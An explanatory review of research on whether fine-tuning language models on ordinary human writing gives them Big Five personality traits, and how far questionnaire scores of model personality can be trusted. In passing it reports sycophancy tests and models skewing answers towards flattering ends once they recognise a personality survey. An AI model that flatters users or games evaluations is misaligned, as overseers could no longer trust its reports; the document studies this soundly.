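# Can fine-tuning on ordinary human text give a language model a personality?

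## What does it mean to give a model a personality with unguided text?

A large language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next word of a text. Companies build these programs from enormous quantities of human writing, and the finished models can answer personality questionnaires. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (Fedorinina, Fattakhova and colleagues, 2026) gave 11 psychological questionnaires to 22 models and found that scores on a standard personality inventory stayed very stable from run to run. Since at least 2022, researchers have tried to change such scores by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new material. Some use unguided text, meaning text by people who weren't asked to display any particular trait, such as student essays, social media posts, novels or court opinions.

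One such text comes from a student in Austin, Texas, who writes freely about a night out on Sixth Street, complains that living at home means answering questions about every outing, and looks forward to a dorm or an apartment next semester. The student also filled in a personality questionnaire, and the essay has five labels based on the answers: high openness, low conscientiousness, low extraversion, high agreeableness and high neuroticism. The essay belongs to a set of 2,467, which average about 770 words. Rajput, Song and colleagues (2026) trained several models on essays from this set in *Evaluation Drift in LLM Personality Induction*. The hope is that, after enough essays, a model will answer a fresh questionnaire as a chosen type of person would. For the Austin student's type, it should agree that it gets stressed easily and deny being the life of the party.

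The psychologists James Pennebaker and Laura King collected the essays from introductory psychology classes at two Texas universities, according to *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025). The writers, mostly first-year students, were asked to write whatever came to mind in a short time, according to *PsyCoT* (2023), and they rated themselves on a 44-item questionnaire. Researchers commonly split these ratings at the median, so "high neuroticism" means that the writer scored above the middle of this group of students, not that the writer was unusually anxious. *Inferred vs traditional personality assessment* (2021) notes that the collection dates do not quite fit the 1999 paper that researchers usually cite for the set.

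### The Big Five

The five labels belong to the Big Five, the description of personality that most of this research uses. Psychologists developed it through factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of answers that rise and fall together across many people. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) describes the five traits as capturing the major dimensions on which personalities vary. Each trait is a scale, and most people fall somewhere between its two ends.

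The table below gives an example of each. The statements come from the 50-item questionnaire used in *Estimating the Personality of White-Box Language Models* (Karra, Nguyen and Tulabandhula, 2022). The replies paraphrase a sample from *BIG5-CHAT* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a collection of dialogues in which one speaker answers the same remark in ten ways. In this sample, a friend has just helped the speaker out of a difficult situation and wants to know how the speaker feels.

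| Trait | A statement that high scorers accept | Reply at the high end | Reply at the low end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness (curiosity, imagination) | "I have a vivid imagination." | The help has sparked an idea for an art project | It was nothing much, let's move on |
| Conscientiousness (order, reliability) | "I get chores done right away." | Let's review what happened and avoid a repeat | Let's forget it and get a drink |
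| Extraversion (sociability, energy) | "I am the life of the party." | Let's celebrate together | I feel drained and want to rest in my room |
| Agreeableness (warmth, cooperation) | "I sympathize with others' feelings." | Your kindness means the world to me | I don't need your sympathy, and I owe you nothing |
| Neuroticism (anxiety, moodiness) | "I get stressed out easily." | Something else is bound to go wrong | I was worried, but I'm much better now |

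The original replies for low openness and low conscientiousness contain almost the same sentence about forgetting the matter and moving on. Traits that psychologists can separate on a questionnaire may look alike in a few lines of text. Some researchers, including Karra and colleagues, report emotional stability instead of its opposite, neuroticism, so a rise in emotional stability in one study corresponds to a fall in neuroticism in another.

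A trait profile combines all five traits. If each trait is either high or low, there are 32 (2⁵) possible profiles, and the Austin student has one of them.

### What the word can mean for a model

In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) start from a definition of human personality as characteristic patterns of thought, feeling and behaviour, but add the word "synthetic" when they apply the term to models. Fedorinina and colleagues define a model's personality more narrowly, as patterns in its questionnaire responses, and warn readers not to take those patterns as evidence of psychological traits in the human sense.

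The narrow meaning of personality, a pattern in a model's outputs, is enough here because one can check whether training changed that pattern without deciding whether the model has an inner life. However, the answer depends on which outputs one checks. Most of the studies have the model pick an option on a five-point scale. Karra and colleagues instead gave the model a statement such as "I am full of ideas", let it continue in its own words, and used a second program to score the continuation. A model could change on one of these measures but not the other, and Serapio-García and colleagues caution that a model that gives agreeable answers on a questionnaire may not behave agreeably in other tasks.

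### The training methods

All the methods build on next-word training. A training program feeds the model a passage, and at each point the model assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, every token, which is a word or part of one). The program then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the word the human wrote slightly more probable. Pretraining, the first and longest stage of building a model, repeats this step across a vast body of text.

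Continued pretraining applies the same step to an existing model and a new set of documents. The documents are plain text rather than questions with model answers. In *Experiences Build Characters*, Wang, Zhuang and Liu (2026) used this method to make eleven variants of Llama-3-8B, an openly available model from Meta, from material such as court opinions, classic literature, biomedical papers and programmers' forums.

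In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), each training example pairs a prompt with a reply. The model still learns by predicting words, but it learns to predict the reply from the prompt, so a researcher can use the prompt to label the reply. If the prompt describes a person low in extraversion and the reply is an essay by such a person, the model can learn to associate the description with a way of writing. The raw documents used in continued pretraining have no separate prompt, so they lack such a label unless someone writes it into the text.

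Preference-based fine-tuning adds a second reply that the model should avoid. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) makes the chosen reply more probable relative to the rejected one, and uses a frozen copy of the starting model to keep the new model from drifting too far. Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) trains the model to imitate the chosen reply and penalises the rejected one in the same step, without a frozen copy. Despite the name, nobody has to prefer one text to the other. Rajput and colleagues paired each essay with three rejected texts, drawn at random from essays whose writers had a different profile. Li and colleagues rejected the reply from the opposite end of the same trait, so a warm reply was paired with a cold one.

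Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) can carry out any of these methods with little computing power. It keeps the model's original weights fixed and trains a small set of added weights, which alter the model's output. Rajput's group and Li's group both used it, and Rajput's group trained each open model on a single graphics card.

### Who gets to see the trait

Studies that sound alike differ in how the trait enters the training, and three arrangements need separate names.

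Trait-labelled training names the trait in the prompt. In BIG5-CHAT, a set of 100,000 dialogues, each training prompt describes the model as a person with a given level of a trait, such as high openness, and the reply shows how such a person might talk. The dialogues draw on human text only indirectly. Li and colleagues trained models on Facebook posts by people with known trait scores, then used those models to steer another model as it wrote the dialogues.

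Trait-selected training leaves the trait label out and relies on which texts are chosen. Karra and colleagues took written answers from a 2019 machine-learning competition, kept those that scored above 4 out of 5 on a given trait, and trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on them. They did this separately for each trait, and their description of the training mentions no label in the text. The text was still not entirely unguided, because the writers were answering questions about imagined situations that the test's designers had created to bring out the traits. Nobody told the writers to act extraverted, but the questions gave them a chance to show extraversion that a free essay might not.

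Unselected training uses text that researchers chose for reasons other than the writers' personality traits. Wang and colleagues chose theirs by subject. In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) chose tweets with fewer than 30 tokens and more than 500 likes, retweets, replies and quotes combined. Popular tweeters may well differ in personality from unpopular ones, but the researchers did not use trait scores to choose the tweets.

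Studies also differ in how they test the model after training. Some researchers name the trait again in the test, for example by telling the model to answer as a highly open person before presenting the questionnaire. Others present only the questionnaire.

| Study | Human text behind the training | Trait named in training? | Trait named at test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rajput and colleagues | Student essays | Yes, all five | Yes, all five |
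| Li and colleagues | Facebook posts, by way of generated dialogues | Yes, one at a time | Yes, one at a time |
| Karra and colleagues | Answers by high scorers on a trait | No | No |
| Wang and colleagues | Documents grouped by subject | No | No |
| Xing and colleagues | Short, popular tweets | No | No |

A good score is weaker evidence that training gave a model a personality when the test prompt names the trait, because many models can play a part on request without extra training. Li and colleagues gave a 70-billion-parameter Llama model a one-line instruction to be a person high or low in a trait, before any training on BIG5-CHAT. On a five-point questionnaire, it averaged 5.0 for the high instruction and 1.6 for the low one. After supervised fine-tuning on BIG5-CHAT, the averages were 5.0 and 1.3. Nearly all of the gap between high and low was there before the fine-tuning, which widened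 it from 3.4 points to 3.7.

The phrase "without explicit trait instructions" can mislead, because it may be true of the people who wrote the text but not of the model. Rajput and colleagues set out to learn whether "unguided text" can induce personality. The students wrote their essays without guidance, but the researchers' training prompt told the model to write as a person positive or negative in each of the five traits, and their test prompt told it to answer as if it were such a person. The experiment can therefore show whether natural essays teach a model to act on those labels. If it fails, the same essays might still shift a model that never saw a label, and success would not have shown that the essays alone were enough.

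### A shift and a chosen profile

The evidence addresses two questions, whether the training changes the model's personality scores at all and whether it moves them to a profile that somebody chose beforehand. Training could change the scores without producing the chosen profile.

Comparing scores before and after training isn't enough to show that the text itself changed a model's personality, since almost any further training can disturb a model. As a control, Xing and colleagues ran the same training on long tweets that had no engagement. Their Llama model's extraversion score, on a scale from 0 to 100, rose from 26.4 to 54.1 after training on popular tweets, but it also rose to 44.3 after training on the control tweets. About two-thirds of the rise therefore occurred without the popular tweets. Agreeableness barely changed with the control tweets (75.6 to 75.3) but fell to 64.3 with the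 popular ones, so the choice of tweets does seem to have caused that drop.

To answer the second question, the researcher has to name a target in advance. Wang and colleagues saw openness fall from 3.13 to 2.77, on a five-point scale, in the variant they trained on court opinions. They had not set out to make the model less open, so this result bears only on the first question. Karra and colleagues did have targets, and their results show that the two questions can have different answers. After they trained GPT-2 on answers by highly agreeable people, its agreeableness score fell slightly, from 3.41 to 3.33. The biggest gain was in openness, which this text was not meant to raise and which rose from 2.97 to 3.42.

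A full profile is much harder to get right than a single trait. If each trait is scored high or low, blind guessing gets a given trait right half the time and all five right about 3% of the time. A method that gets each trait right 80% of the time, with independent errors, will get the whole profile right only about a third of the time. At 60% per trait, the figure drops to 8%. For this reason Rajput and colleagues count exact matches, in which a single wrong trait makes the whole attempt a failure. Their fine-tuned GPT-3.5, another OpenAI model, came close with the student from Austin. It was right on openness, conscientiousness, agreeableness and neuroticism, which is a respectable score trait by trait, but it predicted high extraversion for a student whose questionnaire answers had scored low, so the attempt did not count as a match.

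## How is a model's personality measured, and how far can the scores be trusted?

Most trait scores for language models come from questionnaires that psychologists wrote for people. The IPIP-NEO has 300 short statements, 60 for each Big Five trait, and a shorter version has 120. The Big Five Inventory (BFI) has 44 statements, and its revision, the BFI-2, has 60. In all four, test-takers rate from 1 to 5 how well each statement describes them.

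*Evaluating and Inducing Personality in Pre-trained Language Models* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2022) introduced the Machine Personality Inventory (MPI), which puts this format into a prompt. The model reads a statement about itself and picks one of five lettered options, from "very accurate" to "very inaccurate". The statements come from the same public pool as those in the IPIP-NEO.

*Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?* (2024) introduced TRAIT, a test that asks a model to choose what to do in concrete situations instead of describing itself. A conscientiousness item might describe a report due tomorrow and an invitation for tonight, then offer several things to do. TRAIT uses situations because, according to the paper, a model's answers about itself may not match what it does in realistic ones.

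Researchers can also let the model write freely and have a person or a program rate the text, as Karra and colleagues did with GPT-2. In *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models*, Nagao, Terao and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 hold ten-turn conversations with another AI agent and asked a second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to rate each trait from 1 to 5. They also had a third model rate the English conversations. The two judges' ratings correlated at 0.90 for neuroticism but only 0.50 for agreeableness (1 would be perfect agreement, 0 none). The researchers didn't compare either judge's ratings with those of human readers.

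### Scoring a few answers by hand

Some statements are reverse-keyed, meaning that agreement counts against the trait. On a five-point scale, the score for such a statement is 6 minus the answer. The table shows three imaginary models' answers and scores for three agreeableness statements from the IPIP-NEO. Where the two differ, an arrow points from the answer to the score.

| Statement | Warm model | Model that always answers 3 | Model that always answers 5 |
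|---|---|---|---|
| "Trust others" | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| "Use others for my own ends" (reverse-keyed) | 2 → 4 | 3 | 5 → 1 |
| "Love to help others" | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Average | 4.33 | 3.00 | 3.67 |

With equal numbers of ordinary and reverse-keyed statements, the model that always answers 5 would also average exactly 3. A model that picks numbers at random would average about 3, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the mean) of 1.41 for each answer. When a trait score averages 60 statements, about 95% of random scores fall between 2.6 and 3.4. The BFI has only about nine statements per trait, so more than a quarter of random scores fall below 2.5 or above 3.5. A researcher who calls everything above 3 "high" would get a complete trait profile from answers that have nothing to do with the statements.

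Something similar happened with GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-weight version of GPT-2. *Have Large Language Models Developed a Personality?* (2023) gave it a 1,000-item version of the MPI, and its five scores fell between 3.05 and 3.46. The standard deviations of its answers ran from 1.63 to 1.87. The maximum on a five-point scale is 2, so most of the scored answers must have been 1s and 5s. A model that keeps picking the same extreme option would produce this pattern, because reverse-keying turns many of its 5s into 1s. When the researchers reversed the order of the options for the same statements, the scores stayed near 3 (2.88 to 3.07), but the standard deviations dropped to between 0.47 and 0.84 because most answers were now near the middle of the scale.

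If a model's average extraversion score falls from 3.8 to 3.1 after fine-tuning, the model may be describing itself as less outgoing, or it may have stopped responding to the content of the statements. The average alone isn't enough to tell which happened. It helps to check how spread out the answers are and whether the model still disagrees with a statement after agreeing with its opposite.

### How the format changes the score

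Gupta, Song and Anumanchipalli (2023), in *Self-Assessment Tests are Unreliable Measures of LLM Personality*, gave ChatGPT and three Llama 2 models all 300 IPIP-NEO statements, using each of three prompts that earlier researchers had used for such tests. They also reversed the order of the options or the direction of the scale. The table gives some of ChatGPT's average scores.

| How the prompt presented the scale | Open. | Consc. | Extra. | Agree. | Neuro. |
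|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lettered options, "very accurate" first | 4.48 | 4.35 | 4.57 | 3.72 | 4.27 |
| Numbered options, 1 for "very much like me" | 3.32 | 3.30 | 3.22 | 3.08 | 3.20 |
| A number, 1 for agree and 5 for disagree | 2.57 | 2.53 | 2.47 | 2.68 | 2.52 |
| A number, 1 for disagree and 5 for agree | 3.60 | 3.53 | 3.60 | 3.22 | 3.55 |

The prompt makes more difference than the trait. All five scores go up and down together, neuroticism included, which looks much more like a reaction to the layout than like a personality. The last two rows are odd in another way: for every trait, the two scores add up to roughly 6. That would happen if ChatGPT gave much the same numbers whichever way the scale ran. (It would also happen if the model answered consistently and the scoring did not flip with the scale.)

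Gupta and colleagues ran 30 statistical comparisons between prompts for each model. ChatGPT's scores differed significantly in 29 of them. The scores of the three Llama 2 models differed significantly in 24, 26 and 19, with the fewest differences for the largest model. People's scores on such tests, by contrast, hardly depend on the order of the options.

These results are compatible with the very stable scores that Fedorinina and colleagues found from run to run, because a model can give consistent answers to the same prompt and still answer differently when the prompt changes. Tosato, Helbling and colleagues, in *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements* (2026), measured the effect of changing the prompt. They used 250 question orders and 100 paraphrases of each question, and collected more than two million answers. Larger models varied less, but even those with over 400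 billion weights had standard deviations above 0.3 on a five-point scale. That figure describes answers to single questions. A trait score averages several questions, so it should vary less, provided that the errors don't all go the same way. Letting a model reason before it answered usually made its answers more variable.

Models also tend to give answers that make them look good. In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024) gave models a 100-item Big Five questionnaire in batches, starting a new conversation for each batch. When the batch size increased from one question to twenty, GPT-4's openness score rose from 3.31 to 4.09 and its neuroticism score fell from 2.87 to 2.02. Across the five traits, its scores moved an average of 0.82 points towards the desirable end, or 1.20 times the standard deviation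 among people. Given five questions, GPT-4 identified them as part of a personality survey more than 90% of the time. Telling it that it was taking a personality survey shifted its answers about as much as asking five questions together.

A tendency to agree regardless of content explains only part of this. When Salecha and colleagues reworded every statement to mean the opposite, the shift shrank to 0.54 human standard deviations. The effect also varied a lot between models. Going from one question to ten shifted Llama 3's scores by 0.98 standard deviations and Llama 2's by 0.18.

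GPT-4's shift of 0.82 points is more than twice the 0.36-point fall in openness that Wang and colleagues saw after training a model on court opinions. A change in procedure could therefore easily outweigh an effect of training. Fine-tuning might also make a model worse at recognising a personality test, and its scores would then become less flattering even if its behaviour didn't otherwise change.

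Temperature, which controls how random each word choice is, has a less certain effect. Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou (2025), in *Decoding Emergent Big Five Traits in Large Language Models*, gave the BFI-2 to six fairly small models at 21 temperatures between 0 and 2. At higher temperatures, the models tended to score lower on neuroticism (a correlation of −0.59) and higher on extraversion (0.50), while the other three traits had no significant correlation with temperature. But they asked each question only once per setting, and answers became erratic above a temperature of about 0.5. *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* repeated the BFI 20 times on three OpenAI models and found that temperature changed the spread of the scores but hardly changed their averages. Using a low, fixed temperature avoids most of these problems.

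Changing the question format can change which models score high or low. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote 300 items about things that chatbots do, such as adding disclaimers nobody asked for. 240 were statements to rate from 1 to 5, and 60 were scenarios with four options to choose from. Both formats covered the same twelve tendencies, but their rankings of the 25 models were unrelated (an average correlation of −0.07). Having to choose one option does prevent a model from agreeing with everything, but a study that switches from ratings to scenarios halfway can't treat the two sets of scores as interchangeable.

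### The strongest case for the tests

The most thorough work supporting the tests is by Serapio-García and colleagues, who gave 18 models the IPIP-NEO, the BFI and 11 other questionnaires. To get variation, they placed each statement in 1,250 prompts, which combined 50 short biographies, five ways of introducing the statement and five ways of presenting the scale. They gave the model each statement separately so that earlier ones couldn't influence its answer. They compared the probabilities the model assigned to the five possible answers instead of having it write one.

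Their first check was reliability, which asks whether the statements for one trait hang together. A common measure is Cronbach's alpha:

α = k/(k − 1) × (1 − S/V)

Here k is the number of statements, S is the sum of each statement's variance, and V is the variance of the total score. If the answers are unrelated, V equals S and alpha is 0. If they rise and fall together, V grows much larger than S and alpha approaches 1. Researchers usually accept an alpha of 0.7 or more. Flan-PaLM 62B, a Google model trained to follow instructions, had an average alpha in the mid to high 0.90s. The alphas for PaLM 62B, which is the same size but lacks that training, ranged from −0.55 to 0.67.

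The second check compared the two main questionnaires. If both measure extraversion, a prompt that makes a model score high on extraversion in one should do the same in the other, and should affect its scores on other traits less. Serapio-García and colleagues required correlations between the questionnaires to be higher for the same trait than for different traits, by at least 0.40 on average.

| Model | Instruction-trained? | Same-trait correlation | Lead over cross-trait correlations |
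|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-PaLM 540B | Yes | 0.90 | 0.51 |
| GPT-4o | Yes | 0.90 | 0.48 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Yes | 0.84 | 0.28 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | Yes | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| Llama 2 70B | No | 0.00 | −0.02 |

GPT-3.5, which Rajput and colleagues fine-tuned on student essays, gives consistent answers but doesn't distinguish the traits well enough to pass. The models without instruction training fail altogether. Gupta and colleagues had the same problem with such models, which often continued the questionnaire with new questions instead of answering it. Training on raw documents could also cause this problem, because it may weaken the instruction-following that the test depends on.

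Finally, Serapio-García and colleagues checked whether the scores correlate with other qualities as they do in people. They mostly did in the larger instruction-trained models, where, for example, agreeableness correlated with low aggression and neuroticism with negative emotion. But the aggression and emotion scores also came from questionnaires, so this check only compares a model's answers on some questionnaires with its answers on others.

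Gupta and colleagues object to the whole design. Alpha is meant for a population of test-takers, and here a single model plays all 1,250 of them. They compare it to asking one person to impersonate many people and then declaring the test valid because of the performances. This is a good objection to the claim that the test reveals a personality of the model's own, but a weaker one to using the test to detect changes in a model's answers. The results show that when something nudges a large instruction-trained model towards one extraverted answer, the other extraverted answers tend to follow, and the change appears on two different questionnaires, which is the minimum a training study needs.

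### Do the scores predict behaviour?

*Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) notes that, besides self-reports, psychologists use ratings by people who know the person and direct records of what the person does. It argues that research on language models should start from direct records of behavior.

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, compared self-reports with behaviour in 12 instruction-trained models. The models filled in the BFI and a self-control questionnaire, then did tasks adapted from psychology. In a card game, the models decided how many cards to turn over at the risk of a penalty. Other tasks measured social bias and how well the models' confidence matched their accuracy. To measure sycophancy, the researchers had a model answer a moral dilemma, then showed it the dilemma again with a user's opposing opinion and recorded whether it changed its answer.

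Only about 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52% went in the direction found in people, and chance would give 50%. The largest models did somewhat better. GPT-4o matched the human direction in 68% of cases and Qwen3 235B in 82%, but only Qwen3 235B was clearly above chance.

Han and colleagues also told the models to be agreeable. Self-reported agreeableness rose sharply, but sycophancy barely changed overall, though the result varied with the wording of the instruction. Agreeableness and giving way on a moral dilemma may be only loosely connected, in which case a weak link in models isn't surprising.

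*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) avoids this problem by turning the questionnaire statements into scenarios. All 25 models rated themselves in the lower half of a seven-point impulsiveness scale, but most leaned towards the impulsive response in the scenarios. The self-reports also did not reliably predict which models would act more impulsively than others.

Choosing traits better suited to chatbots doesn't close the gap between models' self-reports and what people observe. Contreras designed the chatbot-specific items to test whether the gap exists because the Big Five describe people, while chatbots differ from one another in other ways. Each of the 25 models answered every item 30 times, and the answers formed five consistent groups, including guardedness and verbosity. Contreras then collected 2,500 replies to ordinary user requests, and 151 people rated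 a sample of them. The average correlation between the self-reports and the human ratings was 0.09. For guardedness it was −0.14, even though the human ratings of guardedness were the most reliable of the five. The highest was 0.40, for verbosity, but with only 25 models even that could be chance.

Some evidence suggests that the scores do reflect how a model behaves. Serapio-García and colleagues found that prompts which changed a model's trait scores also changed the social media posts it wrote. *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models* (2025) reports that such prompts also affected results on capability and safety tests. In the conversations that Nagao and colleagues collected, naming neuroticism in the prompt accounted for about 93% of the variation in rated neuroticism, but naming agreeableness accounted for only about 5% of the variation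 in rated agreeableness. Tosato and colleagues cite several studies in which self-reports correlated with behaviour, including one on behaviour learned through fine-tuning.

Much of the disagreement arises because studies make different comparisons. Contreras compared different models. A training study compares a model with an earlier version of itself, and a questionnaire that is useless for ranking 25 models might still detect a change within one of them. Han and colleagues made a before-and-after comparison in their agreeableness experiment and found that self-reports changed but behaviour did not. However, they changed the prompt, not the model's weights. Fine-tuning on someone's essays might affect behaviour more than an instruction does, or less, and questionnaire scores alone can't show which.

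### What a training study needs

If a team trains a model on essays by extraverts and its extraversion score stays the same, the team needs a positive control before concluding that such essays have no effect. The simplest is to tell the fine-tuned model to be extremely extraverted, then extremely introverted, and give it the questionnaire both times. Serapio-García and colleagues tried this kind of prompt on 12 models, at nine levels of each trait, and in 11 of them the scores followed the requested level closely. If the fine-tuned model scores near 5 and then near 1, the questionnaire still works on it, and the unchanged score is evidence that the essays had no effect. If it scores about 3 both times, the training has probably damaged the model's ability to take the test.

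That control checks the questionnaire but not the training. To check the training, the team can run the same procedure on text that plainly displays the trait, such as the extraverted replies in BIG5-CHAT. If that doesn't change the score either, the problem may be too few training steps or too small a change to the weights, rather than the essays.

The team also needs a comparison model trained on other text, like the one Xing and colleagues trained on control tweets. Ideally, the other text matches the essays in length, subject and style, and differs only in who wrote it. Essays by introverts from the same class would work well.

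Both the questionnaire and the training need to be repeated. Gupta's and Tosato's results show why the questionnaire needs several wordings and question orders, with the answer options listed in both directions. Each training run needs a different random ordering of the essays. Giving one fine-tuned model a thousand questionnaires yields a very precise score for that model, but doesn't show whether a second run on the same essays would give the same result.

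Rating text is an obvious alternative to self-report, and language models can do some of the rating. In *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*, Wright, Ringwald and colleagues found that seven commercial models' ratings of people's spontaneous thoughts and video diaries agreed with the people's self-reports. The agreement can be modest. In *Large language models can infer psychological dispositions of social media users*, Peters and Matz (2024) found an average correlation of 0.29 between the traits that GPT models inferred from Facebook posts and the users' own reports.

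AI judges' ratings need to be checked against human ratings. For responsiveness, one of Contreras's five traits, the models' self-reports correlated at 0.53 with the ratings of AI judges but only 0.18 with those of people who read the same kind of replies. A team that relied on AI judges alone would have concluded that the self-reports predicted behaviour well.

Even human raters can mistake a writing style for a trait. Nagao and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 came across as more conscientious when it played a salesperson than when it chatted, although the prompt specified no trait. A model trained on court opinions might likewise sound conscientious because legal prose is careful. A model would find it harder to pass on tone alone if the test required it to do something, such as finish a tedious job or keep an earlier commitment.

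## How much of a writer's personality shows in ordinary text?

Training on someone's writing can pass on a trait only if the trait affects the writing. Psychologists were measuring these effects well before anyone fine-tuned a language model, and much of what they know comes from the Texas student essays.

Pennebaker and King gave the students 20 minutes to write, then analysed the essays with Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), a program that uses a dictionary to calculate the share of a text's words in each of several categories. For example, "hate" and "kill" count as anger words, and "talk" and "friend" as social words. The correlations between these shares and the students' traits were statistically significant but small.

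Mairesse, Walker and colleagues (2007), in *Using Linguistic Cues for the Automatic Recognition of Personality*, repeated the analysis on a larger set of 2,479 essays, twelve more than Rajput and colleagues used. The additions came from later years. *Text speaks louder* (Saeteros, Gallardo-Pujol and Ortiz-Martínez, 2025) reports that collection ran from 1997 to 2004, which explains why the dates don't fit the 1999 paper. The table gives some of the stronger correlations in the larger set.

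| Trait | High scorers used more | High scorers used fewer |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | Long words (0.15), articles (0.11) | School words (−0.20), home words (−0.15) |
| Conscientiousness | School words (0.10), time words (0.09) | Anger words (−0.14), swear words (−0.11) |
| Extraversion | Social words (0.08), positive emotion words (0.07) | Long words (−0.09), negations (−0.08) |
| Agreeableness | Family words (0.09), familiar words (0.08) | Anger words (−0.16), swear words (−0.14) |
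| Neuroticism | Negative emotion words (0.18), "I" (0.15) | Articles (−0.11), sports words (−0.09) |

No correlation in the analysis was stronger than 0.20, so no single word category accounted for more than 4% of the variation in a trait. None of the correlations with extraversion, which one might expect to be the easiest trait to spot, reached 0.10.

The cues also overlap. Anger and swearing go with both low agreeableness and low conscientiousness, so a model that learned to swear from students low in one trait would also sound low in the other. Some cues are topics. Students low in openness wrote more about school, and a model trained on their essays might learn to write about homework without becoming less curious.

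### From a correlation to a high-or-low label

A program can predict personality better by combining many weak cues. Mairesse and colleagues trained several standard learning algorithms on 102 measurements of each essay and tested them on other students' essays. The correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.33 for openness and 0.24 for emotional stability.

Those numbers are hard to compare with studies that only ask whether a writer is high or low on a trait. If the predicted and actual scores follow a joint bell curve and the researcher splits both at the median, a simple formula converts one into the other:

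accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

For openness, r is 0.33 and arcsin(0.33)/π is 0.107, so the program should put about 61% of students in the correct half. The best classifier for openness got 62%. For emotional stability, the formula gives 58%, and the best classifier got 57%. Accuracy on the other three traits was 55% or 56%, where guessing would give 50%. If the errors were independent, a program with these accuracies would get all five traits right for about 6% of students, compared with 3% by guessing.

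The high-or-low label loses information. If the median extraversion score is 3.3, students who score 3.2 and 3.4 get opposite labels, while students who score 3.4 and 4.9 get the same one. *Median Split* (McClelland, 2011) shows that, for correlations, the split is equivalent to replacing everyone's score with the average of their half, and concludes that "much is lost and nothing gained". With bell-shaped scores, using the label instead of the score shrinks a correlation of 0.20 between a word category and a trait to about 0.16.

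Even students who differ a lot on the questionnaire write rather similar essays, and this is a bigger problem than the labels. When Mairesse and colleagues dropped the middle third of students, leaving only those with clearly high or low scores, accuracy rose from 55% to 57% for extraversion and from 57% to 60% for emotional stability.

A model could still learn something from the essays, because a cue that is nearly useless for judging one student can be obvious in the average of a thousand. If a word category has a correlation of 0.20 with a trait, the half of the class that scores higher on the trait uses it about a third of a standard deviation more than the lower half. With over 1,200 essays in each half, that difference is easy to detect. But it is small enough that a model that imitated the high half perfectly would write only slightly differently from one that imitated the low half.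 Training would have to exaggerate what is in the essays to produce anything like the gap between high and low scores that Li and colleagues' Llama model showed when told to play each part.

### Do better readers find more?

Word counts ignore context ("I'm not angry" contains an anger word), so a program that reads whole sentences should find more signs of personality. Researchers have since tried many neural networks on the essays, including BERT, a language model from Google. Saeteros and colleagues surveyed the results and found accuracies from just above 50% to over 80%.

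The highest of these figures are hard to believe. By the formula above, 80% accuracy would need a correlation of 0.81 between the program's prediction and the student's questionnaire. In a separate set of recorded conversations, pairs of people who listened to the same speakers agreed with each other at only 0.54 on extraversion and 0.29 on emotional stability. It would be surprising if 20 minutes of stray thoughts told a program so much more. (The same formula would require a correlation of 0.98 for the 93.8% accuracy that Li and colleagues report for a classifier of Facebook posts, so that test was probably easier than sorting ordinary writers at the median.)

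Saeteros and colleagues argue that researchers have focused so much on accuracy that they have neglected to ask what the programs respond to. Their second dataset shows why this matters. It contains posts by about 8,600 members of a forum about the Myers-Briggs types, a popular scheme that personality psychologists regard with suspicion. Many members discuss their own type, so a program can find the answer by looking for letters such as "INTJ". Saeteros and colleagues made a version of the data that hid these terms, which were only 1.6% of the words, and concluded that such self-references cast doubt on earlier accuracy figures.

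The student essays don't allow that shortcut, but they can allow others. The essays are too long for BERT to process at once, so Saeteros and colleagues cut them into pieces of 256 words. With this method, all the pieces of one essay have to go into the same set, either training or test. Otherwise the program can score well by recognising the student.

Ordinary text does contain a real signal of personality, though. Saeteros and colleagues found that the words driving their classifiers' decisions fitted the usual descriptions of the Big Five traits. They had expected only low to moderate accuracy on the essays, because spontaneous writing may not show traits clearly.

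Today's large models don't seem to have exceeded the limit. Peters and Matz found an average correlation of 0.29 when GPT models inferred personality from Facebook posts. That corresponds to about 59% accuracy, within the range that word counting reached on the essays in 2007. The comparison is rough because the writers and the texts were different.

### The impression and the self-report

All these programs were built to predict what people say about themselves, but Mairesse and colleagues found that text can be a better guide to how others see them.

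One study used recordings of 96 people who wore a device that captured random snippets of their daily conversation. The participants rated their own personalities, and observers who had never met them rated them from the recordings. Programs that used the words and the sound of the voice predicted whether observers rated a person high or low with 73% accuracy for extraversion and 74% for emotional stability. No program predicted the self-ratings significantly better than the baseline on any trait.

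Part of this follows from the method, because the observers had only the recordings to go on, while people who rate themselves can draw on their whole lives. The sample was also small. But observers and speakers seemed to attend to different things. Observers tended to rate people who swore more as more emotionally stable (a correlation of 0.27), while swearing had almost no correlation with the speakers' own ratings of their stability (0.06).

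Next-word training teaches a model to imitate how people write. Readers form their impression of a writer's personality from the writing, so this training may change how a model sounds to readers more than how it answers a personality questionnaire.

How much a person talks is one of the best cues to personality, but it is missing from most training text because documents don't show how often people chose to stay quiet. The number of words people spoke in the recordings had a correlation of 0.63 with observed extraversion and 0.29 with self-rated extraversion. In the essays, the correlation between word count and extraversion was only 0.03, presumably because everyone had to write for 20 minutes.

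### When people describe themselves

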